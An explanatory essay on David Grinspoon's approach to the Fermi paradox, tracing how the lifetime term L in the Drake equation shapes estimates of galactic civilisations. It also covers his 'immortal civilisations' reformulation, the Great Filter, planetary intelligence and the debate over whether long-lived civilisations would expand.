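# David Grinspoon on the Fermi Paradox and How Long Technological Civilisations Last

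## Why does the number of civilisations depend on how long they last?

David Grinspoon is an American planetary scientist and astrobiologist who has spent much of his career studying how climates change over the lifetime of Earth-like planets, particularly Venus. Two of his books discuss intelligent life: *Lonely Planets* (2003), on the natural philosophy of alien life, and *Earth in Human Hands* (2016), on how humans have begun to alter the whole planet. He was the first holder of the astrobiology chair created by NASA and the Library of Congress. According to Georgetown University's profile, *David Grinspoon*, he used the post to study the human impact on the Earth and to organise a public symposium on the longevity of human civilisation. He later served as NASA's senior scientist for astrobiology strategy and is now at the Planetary Science Institute. As a child he knew the astronomer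 Carl Sagan through his family, according to Many Worlds' *Do Intelligent Civilizations Across the Galaxies Self Destruct?* (2017). Sagan had worked on the question of how long civilisations last before Grinspoon did. The question goes back to an equation first presented in 1961, when Sagan helped to estimate its values.

### The Drake equation

In 1960 the radio astronomer Frank Drake used an 85-foot dish at Green Bank, West Virginia, to listen for artificial signals from two nearby stars, but heard none. Project Ozma, as the search was called, drew enough attention that an officer of the National Academy of Sciences asked Drake to help convene a meeting on the subject, and Drake had to prepare an agenda. Drake and Sobel (2010) describe how he listed what one would need to know to judge the chances of a future search, then noticed that the items were independent of one another and that multiplying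 them gave N, the number of detectable civilisations now in the Milky Way.

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

| Factor | Meaning | Guess in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| R | stars that form in the Galaxy each year | 1 |
| fp | fraction of those stars with planets | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| ne | planets suitable for life, per star that has planets | 1 to 5 |
| fl | fraction of suitable planets on which life appears | 1 |
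| fi | fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves | 1 |
| fc | fraction of intelligent species that become detectable from other stars | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| L | average time for which a civilisation stays detectable, in years | 1,000 to 100 million |

The lowest guesses for the first six factors give 0.02 civilisations a year, and with an L of 1,000 years, N is 20. The highest guesses give 0.5 a year, and with an L of 100 million years, N is 50 million. Most of that gap comes from L, which varies 100,000-fold, while the first six factors together vary 25-fold. According to Drake and Sobel, the participants took the product of the six to be roughly 1, which leaves N ≈ L. If civilisations last ten thousand years on average, there are about ten thousand of them. By the group's own estimates the product was 2 to 50 times lower than 1, but that difference is small next to the uncertainty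 in L. Otto Struve, who directed the observatory, ended the meeting with a toast to L: "May it prove to be a very large number."

The first six factors, multiplied together, give the rate at which civilisations appear. Drake compared the full calculation to estimating the size of a university by multiplying the number of freshmen who arrive each year by the four years each one stays, and the SETI Institute's *Drake Equation* repeats the comparison. The method assumes that students leave about as fast as they arrive. It fails if some never leave, and Grinspoon replaces L to deal with that case.

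L measures how long a civilisation is detectable, which may be shorter than its life. Drake, in *Reflections on the Equation*, pointed out that cable television and mobile phones are already making the Earth harder to detect, because they radiate far less into space than the transmitters they replace. He also held, half a century after Green Bank, that L was the one factor still very uncertain. Many biologists would disagree. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued that high intelligence has arisen only once among the millions of lineages on Earth and is probably a fluke. If fi is one in a billion and the other factors are unchanged, even an L of a billion years yields about one civilisation in the Galaxy. N is proportional to L whatever the other values are, but L determines whether the Galaxy is crowded only if intelligence is not extremely rare.

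### Few at a time, and far apart

If civilisations aren't rare and have arisen at the Green Bank rate of one a year, the Galaxy has produced about ten billion of them in its roughly ten billion years. If each stays detectable for 1,000 years, only the 1,000 most recent remain, and the other 99.99999 per cent have gone.

The surviving civilisations are also far apart. A thousand of them spread evenly over a disc 100,000 light years across would be about 2,800 light years apart. A question and its answer would take 5,600 years, and the civilisation that asked would have stopped transmitting more than four thousand years before the answer arrived. A longer L gives each civilisation more time to wait and also puts more of them in the same disc, closer together. On these figures, L must be a little over 3,000 years for a typical civilisation to last long enough to question its nearest neighbour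 and receive the reply. Sagan estimates in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that a million civilisations would be about 300 light years apart on average, so an exchange would take 600 years.

Overhearing a civilisation is easier than conversing with it, because a broadcast keeps travelling after its senders have died out. But if a civilisation transmits for 1,000 years, its signals form a shell 1,000 light years thick that takes 1,000 years to pass the Earth, and we have had radio telescopes for less than a century. The chance that any one search succeeds therefore increases with L, the length of time civilisations transmit. Sagan put the number of stars in the Galaxy at up to 250 billion. At that upper figure, even a million civilisations would mean only one star in 250,000 was worth listening to, and a thousand civilisations would mean one in 250 million.

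### Sagan's two fates

Sagan, who had been at Green Bank, soon published a version of the calculation with his own values in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (Sagan, 1963). He assumed that ten new stars form each year, gave intelligence and technology a one-in-ten chance each, and set the other factors at 1, so N came to a tenth of L. He considered two extremes for L. Either a civilisation destroys itself within a century of learning to communicate across space, or it learns to live with itself, in which case it is unlikely to destroy itself later and may last more than 100 million years. The Galaxy would hold fewer than ten civilisations at a time if all of them met the first fate, and more than ten million if all of them met the second.

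Sagan guessed that at least a few per cent of civilisations avoid an early end. That was enough to give an average lifetime, L, of ten million years and a total, N, of a million civilisations. He expected hardly any civilisation to last about ten million years, since most lives would be either much shorter or much longer than the average. Drake used to show lecture audiences how much a few long lifetimes raise the average by asking everyone to write down a value for L. If 90 people in a hundred say 100 years, nine say 2,000 and one says a billion, the mean is about ten million years, and the 99 shorter answers make almost no difference to it.

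The number of civilisations therefore depends on the few that survive, and Sagan's grounds for believing in them were thin. He reasoned that a society past the danger would have the technology to cope with geological upheaval and perhaps with the death of its sun. He gave much less reason to think that a society that got through its first century would be safe from weapons not yet invented. He still held to this view, later calling the dangerous period "technological adolescence". He thought that a single message from space would be very valuable even before anyone had decoded it, because it would show that its senders had survived. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he wrote of civilisations that "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through, while others perish (quoted in Stafforini, *fermi paradox*). Sagan thought that self-destruction determines L, which in turn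 determines N, and this is partly why he campaigned against nuclear war. Shostak (2009) makes the same connection, noting that people have an interest in knowing whether their own species can hope for a long future, quite apart from any search for aliens.

### Shermer's 420 years

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, thought there was no need to guess L, because history is full of civilisations whose dates are known. *Why ET Hasn’t Called* (Shermer, 2002) compiles the durations of 60 of them, from Sumeria and the eight dynasties of Egypt to six modern states of Europe and America. Their durations total 25,234 years, an average of 420.6. The 28 that came after the fall of Rome averaged only 304.5. Shermer got an N of 3.36 using 420.6 years for L, and 2.44 using 304.5 years. He thought these results went a long way towards explaining the silence.

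Much of that emptiness comes from the first six factors in Shermer's equation, which multiply to 0.008 civilisations a year. With the Green Bank figure of about 1 a year, the same average lifetime of 420 years would give an N of about 420. His average is also too low, because he counted civilisations that still exist as if they were ending now.

The more damaging objection is that fallen societies pass on what they knew. Shermer's table counts China's nine dynasties separately, yet each took over the writing, farming and metalwork of the one before. None of the ancient societies could have sent a signal to another star. Shermer (2022), in *Are We Alone in the Cosmos?*, calls the objection cogent but replies that "civilization" in the abstract does not search for extraterrestrials. A particular political and economic body pays for the search, and if it collapses there will be no contact. The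 reply has some force for deliberate beacons, which need funding century after century. It fails for L in general, because a planet whose broadcasters change every three hundred years can still be heard throughout. A collapse from which nobody recovers would cut L short, but Shermer's data contain no examples of one.

### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

In 1950, over lunch at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. The Fermi paradox, named after that remark, is the tension between the expectation that other civilisations exist and the absence of any sign of them. The absence is harder to explain because other civilisations would have had so long to reach us. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) considers self-replicating probes that land, mine raw materials, build copies of themselves and launch them onwards. Travelling at a tenth of the speed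 of light, they could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years. At a hundredth of the speed of light, they could do so within about twenty million. Many planets are billions of years older than the Earth, so any civilisations there could have collapsed and recovered a thousand times and still have arrived here long ago.

If practically all civilisations are short-lived, that would explain why others have not made themselves known to us. Sagan thought it was too early to conclude this. He wrote that such arguments depend on guessing the intentions of beings far more advanced than humans, and that humans may be no more able to notice them than an isolated society in the Amazon basin is to notice the radio traffic passing overhead.

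In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) takes the silence at face value and sets out nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that visibly spreads through space: a suitable star system, self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the stage humanity has reached now, and an explosion of colonisation. Nothing among the billion trillion stars of the observable past seems to have completed all nine, so at least one step must be far harder than it looks. Hanson calls whatever makes it so hard the Great Filter.

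Humanity's prospects depend on where the filter lies. Suppose one star in a thousand reaches the eighth step, where humanity stands today. Then a billion billion civilisations have come this far and none has gone on to spread visibly, so humanity's own chance of doing so can hardly be better than one in a billion billion. Suppose instead that only one star in a billion trillion gets that far. Humanity is then probably the first, and the silence is no evidence about its future. The outlook is therefore worse if the earlier steps were easy, which is why Bostrom hoped that probes would find Mars sterile. A second, independent origin of life in one solar system would mean that life starts easily. That would make it more likely that the filter lies in steps still to come, and fossils of something like a vertebrate would make it more likely still.

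Hanson argues that life's early appearance on Earth doesn't show that the first steps were easy. Suppose a burglar has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. He will almost always fail. When he does succeed, the last three locks take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, so the 100-hour lock looks no harder than the 10-hour one. Similarly, anyone able to study the history of life lives on a planet where every step succeeded in time, so they can infer little from the pace of that history about how improbable the hard steps were.

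Bostrom argues that a future filter would also have to stop nearly every civilisation. A technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers, and that nearly always ruins its discoverers, is a better candidate than asteroids or supervolcanoes, which some civilisations would escape by luck. Such a technology would lead to Sagan's first fate with almost no exceptions.

Hanson's ninth step, however, is expansion, whereas L concerns how long a civilisation lasts. A civilisation could last a billion years without taking that step if it stayed on its own planet and altered nothing that a distant astronomer could see. Hanson and Bostrom both expect such cases to be too few to matter, since living things on Earth fill whatever space they can reach and one expansionist civilisation would be enough to fill the Galaxy. If they are wrong, the sky could look just as empty even with a great many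 old civilisations in the Galaxy.

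## What happens to the equation if some civilisations never die out?

Grinspoon thinks that the Galaxy holds a great many old civilisations. "I think our galaxy is full of species," he wrote in *Lonely Planets*, in a passage quoted in one of the reviews collected as *Praise for Lonely Planets*. He calls the most durable civilisations "the immortals" because they do not die out, though his argument doesn't need their members to live for ever. The idea comes from "Belief", the last of the book's three parts. Grinspoon (2003) warned in the introduction that he would make statements in that part that he could not "rigorously justify".

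### Why the danger might shrink with age

Grinspoon told Many Worlds that, over long periods, catastrophes and extinctions are the rule on any planet. A civilisation could change that by deliberately using technology to protect its world. In *How Long Will We Last?*, Grinspoon (2016) discusses the threats to humanity roughly in the order people will need to deal with them. Within a century, they have to stabilise their numbers and find ways to produce energy and food without wrecking natural systems. Over the next few centuries, they need a defence against asteroids and comets. An object much smaller than the ten-kilometre rock that killed the dinosaurs could devastate civilisation. Astronomers will soon have catalogued most of the dangerous asteroids, but a comet can still arrive from the edge of the solar system with little warning.

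The next threat is natural climate change over tens of thousands of years. Civilisation developed during ten thousand unusually warm and stable years, and another ice age would destroy most farming. Grinspoon would prevent it by geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of a planet's climate. He thinks this would be very risky today, and sensible only in a distant future when people understand the Earth much better. The last threat is the Sun, which grows brighter as it ages and will boil the oceans away in a few billion years. Our descendants might rejuvenate the Sun, shade the Earth, move it to a wider orbit or leave for a younger star.

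Each of these natural threats allows more time for preparation than the one before. A species without technology faces the same risk from asteroids every million years, however long it has lasted, but a civilisation that learns to deflect them removes that risk for as long as it keeps the skill. Its yearly chance of ending therefore falls as it gets older. If that chance keeps falling, the civilisation could last billions of years, and Grinspoon writes that humans could learn to protect the biosphere "almost indefinitely".

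After the first century, however, every item on his list is a natural hazard. Technology also creates dangers, and a civilisation that can steer an asteroid away from a planet could equally steer one towards it. The claim that risk keeps falling is therefore much better supported for comets than for weapons. Grinspoon told Mullen (2003), in *Higher Concepts and Advanced Aliens*, that a species needs spiritual as well as scientific progress to survive natural disasters and avoid self-inflicted ones, and that only a fusion of science and religion could guide it over cosmic stretches of time. He described this as one of the more "out-there" ideas in the book.

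### Living planets and their stars

Grinspoon had a second reason to think in billions of years. He told Mullen (2003), in *Lonely Planets and Rare Earths*, that life is something that happens to a planet rather than on it. He suspects that life can last for billions of years only where it has become part of the planet's chemical and climatic cycles and keeps the environment stable. Nobody knows how hard it is for a planet to reach that state. Once a planet has, he would bet on its biosphere lasting for much of its star's life, which is about ten billion years for a star like the Sun.

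When a star burns out, life on its planets ends too, unless some of it can leave. A biosphere can therefore outlive its star only if it produces intelligent creatures that can live in space and consciously choose to survive. On this view, a civilisation that ruins itself after a few centuries is a brief episode on a planet that may stay alive for billions of years more. If a civilisation does survive, it gives life a future that a biosphere without intelligence could not have.

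The evidence for durable biospheres comes from one planet, and Hanson's warning about inferring odds from the Earth's history applies here too, since observers could only arise on a planet where life had lasted. A durable biosphere also does not imply that its inhabitants will last. Life on Earth has lasted because new species have replaced old ones, and nearly all the species that ever lived are extinct. Even if the argument is right that a civilisation could have a long time in which to exist, it gives no reason to expect the civilisation to survive that long.

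### Replacing L

*Mistakes in the Drake Equation* (Centauri Dreams, 2018) notes that Drake's equation assumes civilisations disappear as fast as they form. If some never die out, their number grows for as long as the Galaxy keeps producing them, instead of levelling off.

Grinspoon therefore replaces L. In the form in which secondary accounts of *Lonely Planets* give it, the new term is fIC × T:

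N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × fIC × T

Here fIC is the fraction of detectable civilisations that become immortal, and T is the number of years the Galaxy has been producing them. T is much easier to estimate than L. According to Charles Lineweaver's work on the ages of planets, Earth-like worlds began to form in the Milky Way about 9.3 billion years ago. The Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species. If that is typical, the first civilisations appeared roughly 5 billion years ago.

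Suppose that one new civilisation appears every ten years, the rate Sagan used in 1963, and that each lasts 200 years, about as long as the Earth has had an industrial one. Then N is 0.1 × 200, or 20. If 1 per cent of them become immortal, a new immortal civilisation appears every thousand years. After 5 billion years there are 5 million immortal civilisations and still only about 20 of the others.

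Immortal civilisations outnumber short-lived ones even if very few civilisations become immortal. The Galaxy has produced 500 million civilisations in 5 billion years, so if one in 25 million becomes immortal, there are 20 immortal civilisations today, as many as there are short-lived ones. At any higher rate, most existing civilisations are immortal, although nearly all that ever arose have died young.

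A single average hides this, as it did in Sagan's calculation. In the 1 per cent case, Drake's original equation gives the right total only if L is about 50 million years, although no civilisation in the example has a lifetime close to that. The average is also misleading about which civilisations a search might find. The immortals' ages are spread evenly from zero to 5 billion years, so only one in 5,000 is less than a million years old. This is why Grinspoon told Mullen that they might seem like gods to us, if they ever thought it a good idea to meet.

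The formula is only as well founded as the value of fIC, which nobody knows. In the book, Grinspoon reports that estimates of how long civilisations last are "totally unconstrained", and a footnote quoted in The Daily Grail's *Lonely Planets, by David Grinspoon* translates this as "not having a freaking clue". He has replaced an unknown lifetime with an unknown fraction, but this lets him ask whether any civilisation can avoid dying out, instead of how long a typical one lasts.

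### If the survivors still run a small risk

The formula is exact only if civilisations appear at a steady rate and the successful ones never die. The first condition matters fairly little. If gamma-ray bursts or a shortage of heavy elements kept the Galaxy barren until a billion years ago, T falls to 1 billion years and the number of immortal civilisations falls from 5 million to 1 million.

Late deaths matter far more. Suppose that every civilisation that has come through its early dangers still runs a constant risk r of ending in any given year. If b new survivors appear each year, the number alive after T years is

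N = b × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

With one new survivor every thousand years (b = 0.001) and T at 5 billion years, the results are:

| Yearly risk of ending | Average life after the early dangers | Survivors alive now |
|---|---|---|
| none | unlimited | 5,000,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion years | 3,900,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion years | 990,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 1,000 |
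| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 10 |

A risk of one in a million a year is only about one in ten thousand per century, which would seem very safe to anyone living under it, but it still cuts the 5 million civilisations to 1,000. Once the risk is well above one in 5 billion a year, deaths catch up with births, the total stops growing, and N is b divided by r, regardless of the Galaxy's age. This is Drake's equation again, with an L of 1/r for the survivors.

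Grinspoon's case therefore needs the risk to keep falling, and a low risk is not enough. If a civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of ending in its first thousand years as a survivor, and the risk stays the same in every later thousand years, its chance of lasting 100,000 years is only about one in 38,000. If the risk instead halves with each new thousand years, 81 per cent of such civilisations never end. Even with a much slower decline, in which the risk is 10 per cent in the first thousand years, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, one in five is still alive after 5 billion years. But a civilisation on that path would have to reduce its yearly risk to about one in ten billion by its billionth year, counting every danger it could create for itself. Deflecting comets and preventing ice ages would remove some of the risk, but one persistent source of accidents or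 wars would stop the decline.

Some of the argument holds even if no civilisation is truly immortal. If the survivors each had a one in 20,000 chance of dying out each year, there would still be 20 of them, as many as the short-lived civilisations. The Galaxy would contain two very different populations, but it would be nearly as empty as before.

### A filter with a hole in it

Hanson counts the chance that a civilisation avoids destroying itself among the steps at which the Great Filter might lie. That chance is close to what Grinspoon's fIC measures, but the two men use it to opposite effect. Grinspoon does without the term "Great Filter" both in his 2003 interviews with Mullen and in *How Long Will We Last?*

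In the worked example, a filter that stops 99 in every 100 civilisations still leaves 5 million immortals, and one that stops all but one in a million leaves 500. The expected number of immortals in the Galaxy drops below one only when fewer than one civilisation in 500 million succeeds. This quantifies Bostrom's point that a future filter would have to stop nearly everyone, because the civilisations that get through never die out and so accumulate.

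Grinspoon's optimism about survival makes the Fermi paradox worse. Five million civilisations, spread through a disc 100,000 light years wide and 1,000 thick, would be a little over 100 light years apart. A probe at a tenth of the speed of light could cross that gap in about 1,200 years, and most of these civilisations would have had more than two billion years to send one. On Hanson's reasoning, either civilisations appear far less often than one every ten years or practically none lasts. Grinspoon avoids this choice by denying that survivors spread. Centauri Dreams' *SETI in the Anthropocene* (2016) quotes his suggestion that long-lived species have "all discarded the expansion imperative", which would make them hard to see.

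### A limit of 5,000 years

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, calculate the longest civilisation lifetime compatible with the absence of contact. They assume that the Galaxy has a million habitable Earth-like planets and that each produces a technological civilisation exactly once. They take each planet to support life for about 5 billion years, based on Earth, where life appeared 3.8 billion years ago and is allowed at most 1.3 billion more. The number of civilisations at any one time is then a million multiplied by L, the lifetime in years, and divided by 5 billion. If ours is the only one in the Galaxy, L can be no more than 5,000 years.

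On the same assumptions, at most one civilisation in a million could be immortal, because fIC × T is no more than 5,000 years and T is 5 billion years. Rahvar and Rouhani describe the 5,000-year limit as a limit on the typical lifetime, but it applies to the average. If 999,999 civilisations in a million lasted 200 years and the other lasted 5 billion, the average lifetime would be about 5,200 years, although the typical lifetime would be only 200.

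The two physicists stress that they have derived a constraint, not a prediction. The constraint is loose because the number of habitable planets could plausibly be anything from 100,000 to 10 million, which would put the limit anywhere from 50,000 years down to 500. They also treat not having found another civilisation as if it meant that none exists. By their own estimate, if there were two civilisations in the Galaxy, a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 200,000 years to get from one to the other. Civilisations that last longer than 5,000 years but less than about 100,000 could therefore coexist without ever meeting.

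They try to close that gap with radio, arguing that signals sent from anywhere in the Galaxy during the past 100,000 years should be reaching us now. This is wrong, because a signal arriving today from a star 10,000 light years away left it 10,000 years ago. If a civilisation there fell silent before that, its last broadcast has already passed us. This helps explain why we might miss short-lived civilisations, but it does little to explain why we would miss immortal ones. If a civilisation in the Galaxy had been transmitting for a billion years, its signals would be reaching us now.

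The limit depends most on the assumption that every habitable planet gives rise to technology. If one in a thousand does, the average lifetime can be up to 5 million years, and one civilisation in a thousand can be immortal. If only one in a million does, the Earth is probably the only case in the Galaxy, and the limit disappears.

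## What must a civilisation learn in order to last, and could we see it?

Grinspoon's immortal civilisations must have avoided destroying themselves, and the oldest must also have stayed out of our sight for billions of years. In *Earth in Human Hands*, he attributes both to one ability, which he calls planetary intelligence.

### Planetary intelligence

Grinspoon is not sure that building cities and spacecraft makes humans intelligent. In *'Earth in Human Hands'*, an interview with Nola Taylor Redd of Space.com about his book of the same name, he defined true intelligence as the ability "to not wipe oneself out" and to fit technology sustainably into a planet's systems. He said humans can glimpse this kind of intelligence but may not have it yet. He suspects that some species develop it and live for a very long time, while the rest do not.

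Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) define planetary intelligence in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* as the acquisition and use of collective knowledge on the scale of a whole planet, where that knowledge has become part of how the planet's systems work. They give the rescue of the ozone layer as an early example. When people learned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of industrial gases, were eroding it, governments agreed to phase them out. The three authors call this case only "nascent", because separate individuals and governments still made the decisions.

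They describe four stages through which an inhabited planet might pass. The last two involve a technosphere, the combined activity of a planet's technology.

| Stage | On the Earth | What life or technology does | Likely atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | until about 2.5 billion years ago | life has little influence on air, oceans and rock | near chemical equilibrium, perhaps mostly carbon dioxide |
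| Mature biosphere | from then until industry | life shapes the whole planet and may help to stabilise it | far from equilibrium, for example rich in oxygen |
| Immature technosphere | today | technology pushes the planet into new states by accident | new pollutants such as CFCs, altered carbon dioxide and methane |
| Mature technosphere | not yet reached | a civilisation deliberately keeps itself and its planet stable | any gas may be at a level the civilisation has chosen |

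Bacteria took the Earth into the second stage by filling the air with oxygen. Some of the oxygen formed the ozone layer, which has shielded life from ultraviolet light ever since. A system that keeps producing the conditions for its own existence is called autopoietic, and Frank and colleagues think present-day civilisation is not. It has other features on their list, such as unplanned collective behaviour and worldwide networks that carry meaningful information, but it is degrading the stable climate in which it developed. They therefore think the Earth has less planetary intelligence today than it had before humans built a technosphere.

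In the mature stage, a civilisation would adapt its activities to the planet's limits and intervene to keep the planet within them. It would repair the ozone layer and the climate over decades or centuries, deflect city-destroying asteroids over thousands of years, and perhaps alter its star over millions. Frank and colleagues don't think this requires a world government, since many local decisions could add up to it. A benevolent dictator arguably wouldn't count, because control would be centralised.

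They also give a ratio, from earlier modelling work, for how dangerous a civilisation's growth is to itself:

γ = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

S is the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, P the carbon dioxide each person produces, N the largest population the planet can support, B the birth rate without technology, and ΔT the warming the civilisation can bear. If γ is above 1, the population changes the climate faster than the planet's own processes do, and within a few generations the warming exceeds what the civilisation can bear. In one run, starting from Earth in 1850, the crisis begins around the year 2800 and the population halves within three centuries. Halving each person's emissions would halve γ. A value below 1 gives a civilisation time to act, but it may still lack the wisdom to do so. The University of Rochester, where Frank works, presents the paper as a thought experiment.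 Nobody knows of a planet in the fourth stage.

### The inevitable expansion fallacy

Astronomers have more often measured progress by how much power a civilisation uses. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed three types: Type I uses all the energy available on its planet, Type II all that of its star and Type III all that of its galaxy. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) cites an estimate that puts humanity at about 0.73 on a version of the scale that allows decimals. Each tenth of a point on that version is a tenfold increase in power, so a Type I civilisation would use roughly 500 times as much as humans do now.

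According to Centauri Dreams, Grinspoon calls the assumption behind the scale the "inevitable expansion fallacy". He accepts that multiplying makes sense for simple organisms, because it protects them from extinction. But in a finite container such as a dish, bacteria multiply exponentially until they run out of food or poison themselves, and then their numbers crash. He told Redd that "there is no future in this thoughtless, cancerous expansion", and he infers that any species that lasts must have stopped growing before it reached such a crash.

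Calculations of energy use support Grinspoon's view. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, note that all energy use ends in waste heat, which limits how much energy a civilisation can use before it makes its planet uninhabitable. Humans use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If nuclear power allowed consumption to grow by 1 per cent a year, waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight in about 870 years and warm the planet by some 50 degrees. Moving into space would help only for a while. At the same growth rate, humanity would need the energy output of an entire galaxy in about 5,300 years, but it could not spread across ours in that time, because even light takes 100,000 years to cross it. Yet *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) points out that projections made for the search for alien technology still often assume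 continuous exponential growth.

Haqq-Misra and Baum applied this to the Fermi paradox before Grinspoon did, in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009). They noted that the paradox relies on the analogy that aliens should have filled the Galaxy as humans filled the Earth. But exponential growth in human populations is often, and perhaps always, unsustainable. Other populations, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have grown slowly, and nobody doubts that they are intelligent. The silence would then be evidence only against civilisations that keep up rapid growth. Slow-growing ones might exist, as might the remnants of empires that expanded and collapsed. Grinspoon needs the survivors to be both numerous and immortal, but Haqq-Misra and Baum claimed neither.

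### Technology that looks like nature

Grinspoon's answer to Fermi is that lasting civilisations may be "all over the place" without being obvious. A species that has stopped growing has no use for structures the size of a solar system, and if its technology works in harmony with its planet, a distant astronomer may see only a living world. The novelist Arthur C. Clarke wrote that sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Grinspoon asked Redd whether it might instead be indistinguishable from nature, "or hard to distinguish".

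The Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder rewrote Clarke's line in the same way. Centauri Dreams' *Stapledon's Hawk* (2022) presents his idea as a question about whether life, if it is common, must evolve until its works look like nature. Schroeder's earlier novel *Permanence* (2002) is bleaker. Ćirković (2009) explains in *Fermi's Paradox* that the novel treats toolmaking as an adaptation like any other, which evolution discards once it stops being useful, so intelligent species eventually return to living without technology. Ćirković doubts that evolution must always work like this, and asks why we don't see the ruins such species would leave. Grinspoon's survivors, by contrast, keep their technology and choose to make it unobtrusive.

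The sky could also look empty for a duller reason. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, favours the view that the Galaxy has a modest number of civilisations, none of them spectacularly advanced. On this view, they leave no visible marks because they lack the technology to do so, and Corbet does not have to assume that they are wise.

### The civilisation that breaks the rule

Grinspoon's explanation works only if every surviving civilisation shows restraint, because a single exception would have had ample time to fill the Galaxy. Ćirković regards this as the main weakness of any explanation that has to work separately on each civilisation. He prefers a single cause that acts on many at once, such as a gamma-ray burst that sterilises much of the Galaxy.

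The problem gets worse if there are many immortal civilisations. The earlier example had 5 million of them, with ages spread evenly up to 5 billion years. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of ever becoming expansionist, we should expect five that did, and the chance of there being none would be under 1 per cent. They could also change their minds. Between them they have lived about 12 million billion years, so even if the chance of one deciding to expand were one in a million billion per year, about a dozen would have set out to fill the Galaxy.

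Grinspoon told Redd he assumes that truly intelligent species would not be bound by the biological urge to multiply, then added that he doesn't think "anybody can know anything about advanced aliens". This doesn't answer the objection that the silence would require millions of independent decisions not to expand. His argument about growth is a better defence. If expansion is fatal everywhere for the same mathematical reason, civilisations that expand will all fail, and the silence no longer requires those decisions.

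### Does space remove the trap?

This defence works only if expansion through space is as dangerous as growth on a planet. Haqq-Misra and Baum concede that it may not be, since the limit to growth might lie at the scale of a solar system or beyond. Colin McInnes calculated that a population that grows by 1 per cent a year and spreads outwards to avoid crowding would fill a sphere 300 light years in radius after about 8,000 years. Its frontier would then have to move faster than light to keep up. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, repeated the calculation with a frontier that moves at a twentieth of the speed of light. The population then reaches its limit after 7,000 years, at a radius of 15 light years, which includes only 52 stars.

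Exponential growth therefore fails in space too. But a civilisation could spread without it, by holding its numbers steady on every settled world and sending out an occasional ship. Suppose that settlers take 10,000 years to reach a star ten light years away, establish themselves and launch a ship of their own. That pace is hardly reckless, yet their frontier would cross the Galaxy in 100 million years, a fiftieth of the time available. Slow growth might explain why a young civilisation has not reached us, but Grinspoon's immortals would have had time to arrive unless they had almost completely stopped spreading.

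Wiley also doubts that collapse would spread from one star to another. If a world could launch 200 colonists every 20 years and divided them among four neighbours, each would receive two or three people a year, far too few to overcrowd it. Easter Island's collapse did not spread to the other Polynesian islands. On his view, every newly settled system improves the chance that some part of the species survives, so a civilisation that wanted to last would have a reason to expand.

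Wiley's other argument is weaker. He points out that Western civilisation, not the !Kung San, took over the Earth, because it expanded fast. This shows that expansion wins territory, but the West has been expanding for only a few centuries, and the dispute is over whether its way of life can last for even ten thousand years.

### True by definition?

If intelligence means the ability to endure, we learn nothing about the Galaxy from the claim that truly intelligent civilisations endure. Grinspoon defends the definition as practical because longevity matters so much to the search for other civilisations that it makes sense to single out those that have it. That is a reasonable choice of words, but the factual claims are that some civilisations do endure, and that they do so by giving up expansion.

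The definition makes the second claim look better supported than it is. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, Grinspoon describes planetary intelligence as an escape from mindless drives to multiply and expand, and suggests that we see no vast alien works because "advanced intelligences are not stupid". But a species that settled a thousand star systems and was still flourishing a billion years later would pass his test of endurance while failing his test of restraint. Whether such a species is possible depends on engineering and ecology, so a definition of intelligence can't rule it out.

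### Travel without conquest

Grinspoon expects wise civilisations to explore space, because they need spacecraft to deflect asteroids and must study other planets to understand their own. Centauri Dreams' *The Starship in our Future* (2016) quotes a passage in which he looks forward to interstellar travel as a project that people begin for their descendants to finish, like a cathedral: "Going interstellar means going long." On his account, a wise civilisation gives up endless growth but can still explore. Haqq-Misra and Baum likewise suggest that slow-growing civilisations could send small, long-lived probes to other stars.

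That removes the contradiction, but a difficulty remains. In the example above, half of the immortals are more than 2.5 billion years old, so many would already have had to cope with a brightening star or leave it. Any that left would have moved a whole society to another star, and only continued restraint would keep them from doing it again.

### Looking for an engineered planet

Grinspoon thinks patient astronomers might still find such a civilisation, because it would alter its planet on purpose. He told Redd that it would prevent asteroid impacts and dangerous swings of climate, and that humans will be engineering the Earth too if they are still here in 10,000 or 100,000 years. Centauri Dreams' *Looking for Technosignatures* (2016) quotes him on the signs he would look for. The atmosphere might contain unexpected compounds such as CFCs. The planet might reflect light oddly, or have a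 pattern of day and night brightness that suggested mirrors. Its climate might seem to have been held at an early stage of its history while its star aged.

A telescope shows a planet only as it is now. An astronomer who watched one for ten years couldn't tell that its inhabitants had prevented its last three ice ages, and a planet whose inhabitants deflect asteroids looks the same as one that asteroids have happened to miss. A steady climate is also poor evidence of engineering, since rock weathering, helped by living things, regulates the Earth's climate over long periods without anyone intending it. Astronomers would have to detect the tools themselves, such as the gases or mirrors used to control the climate.

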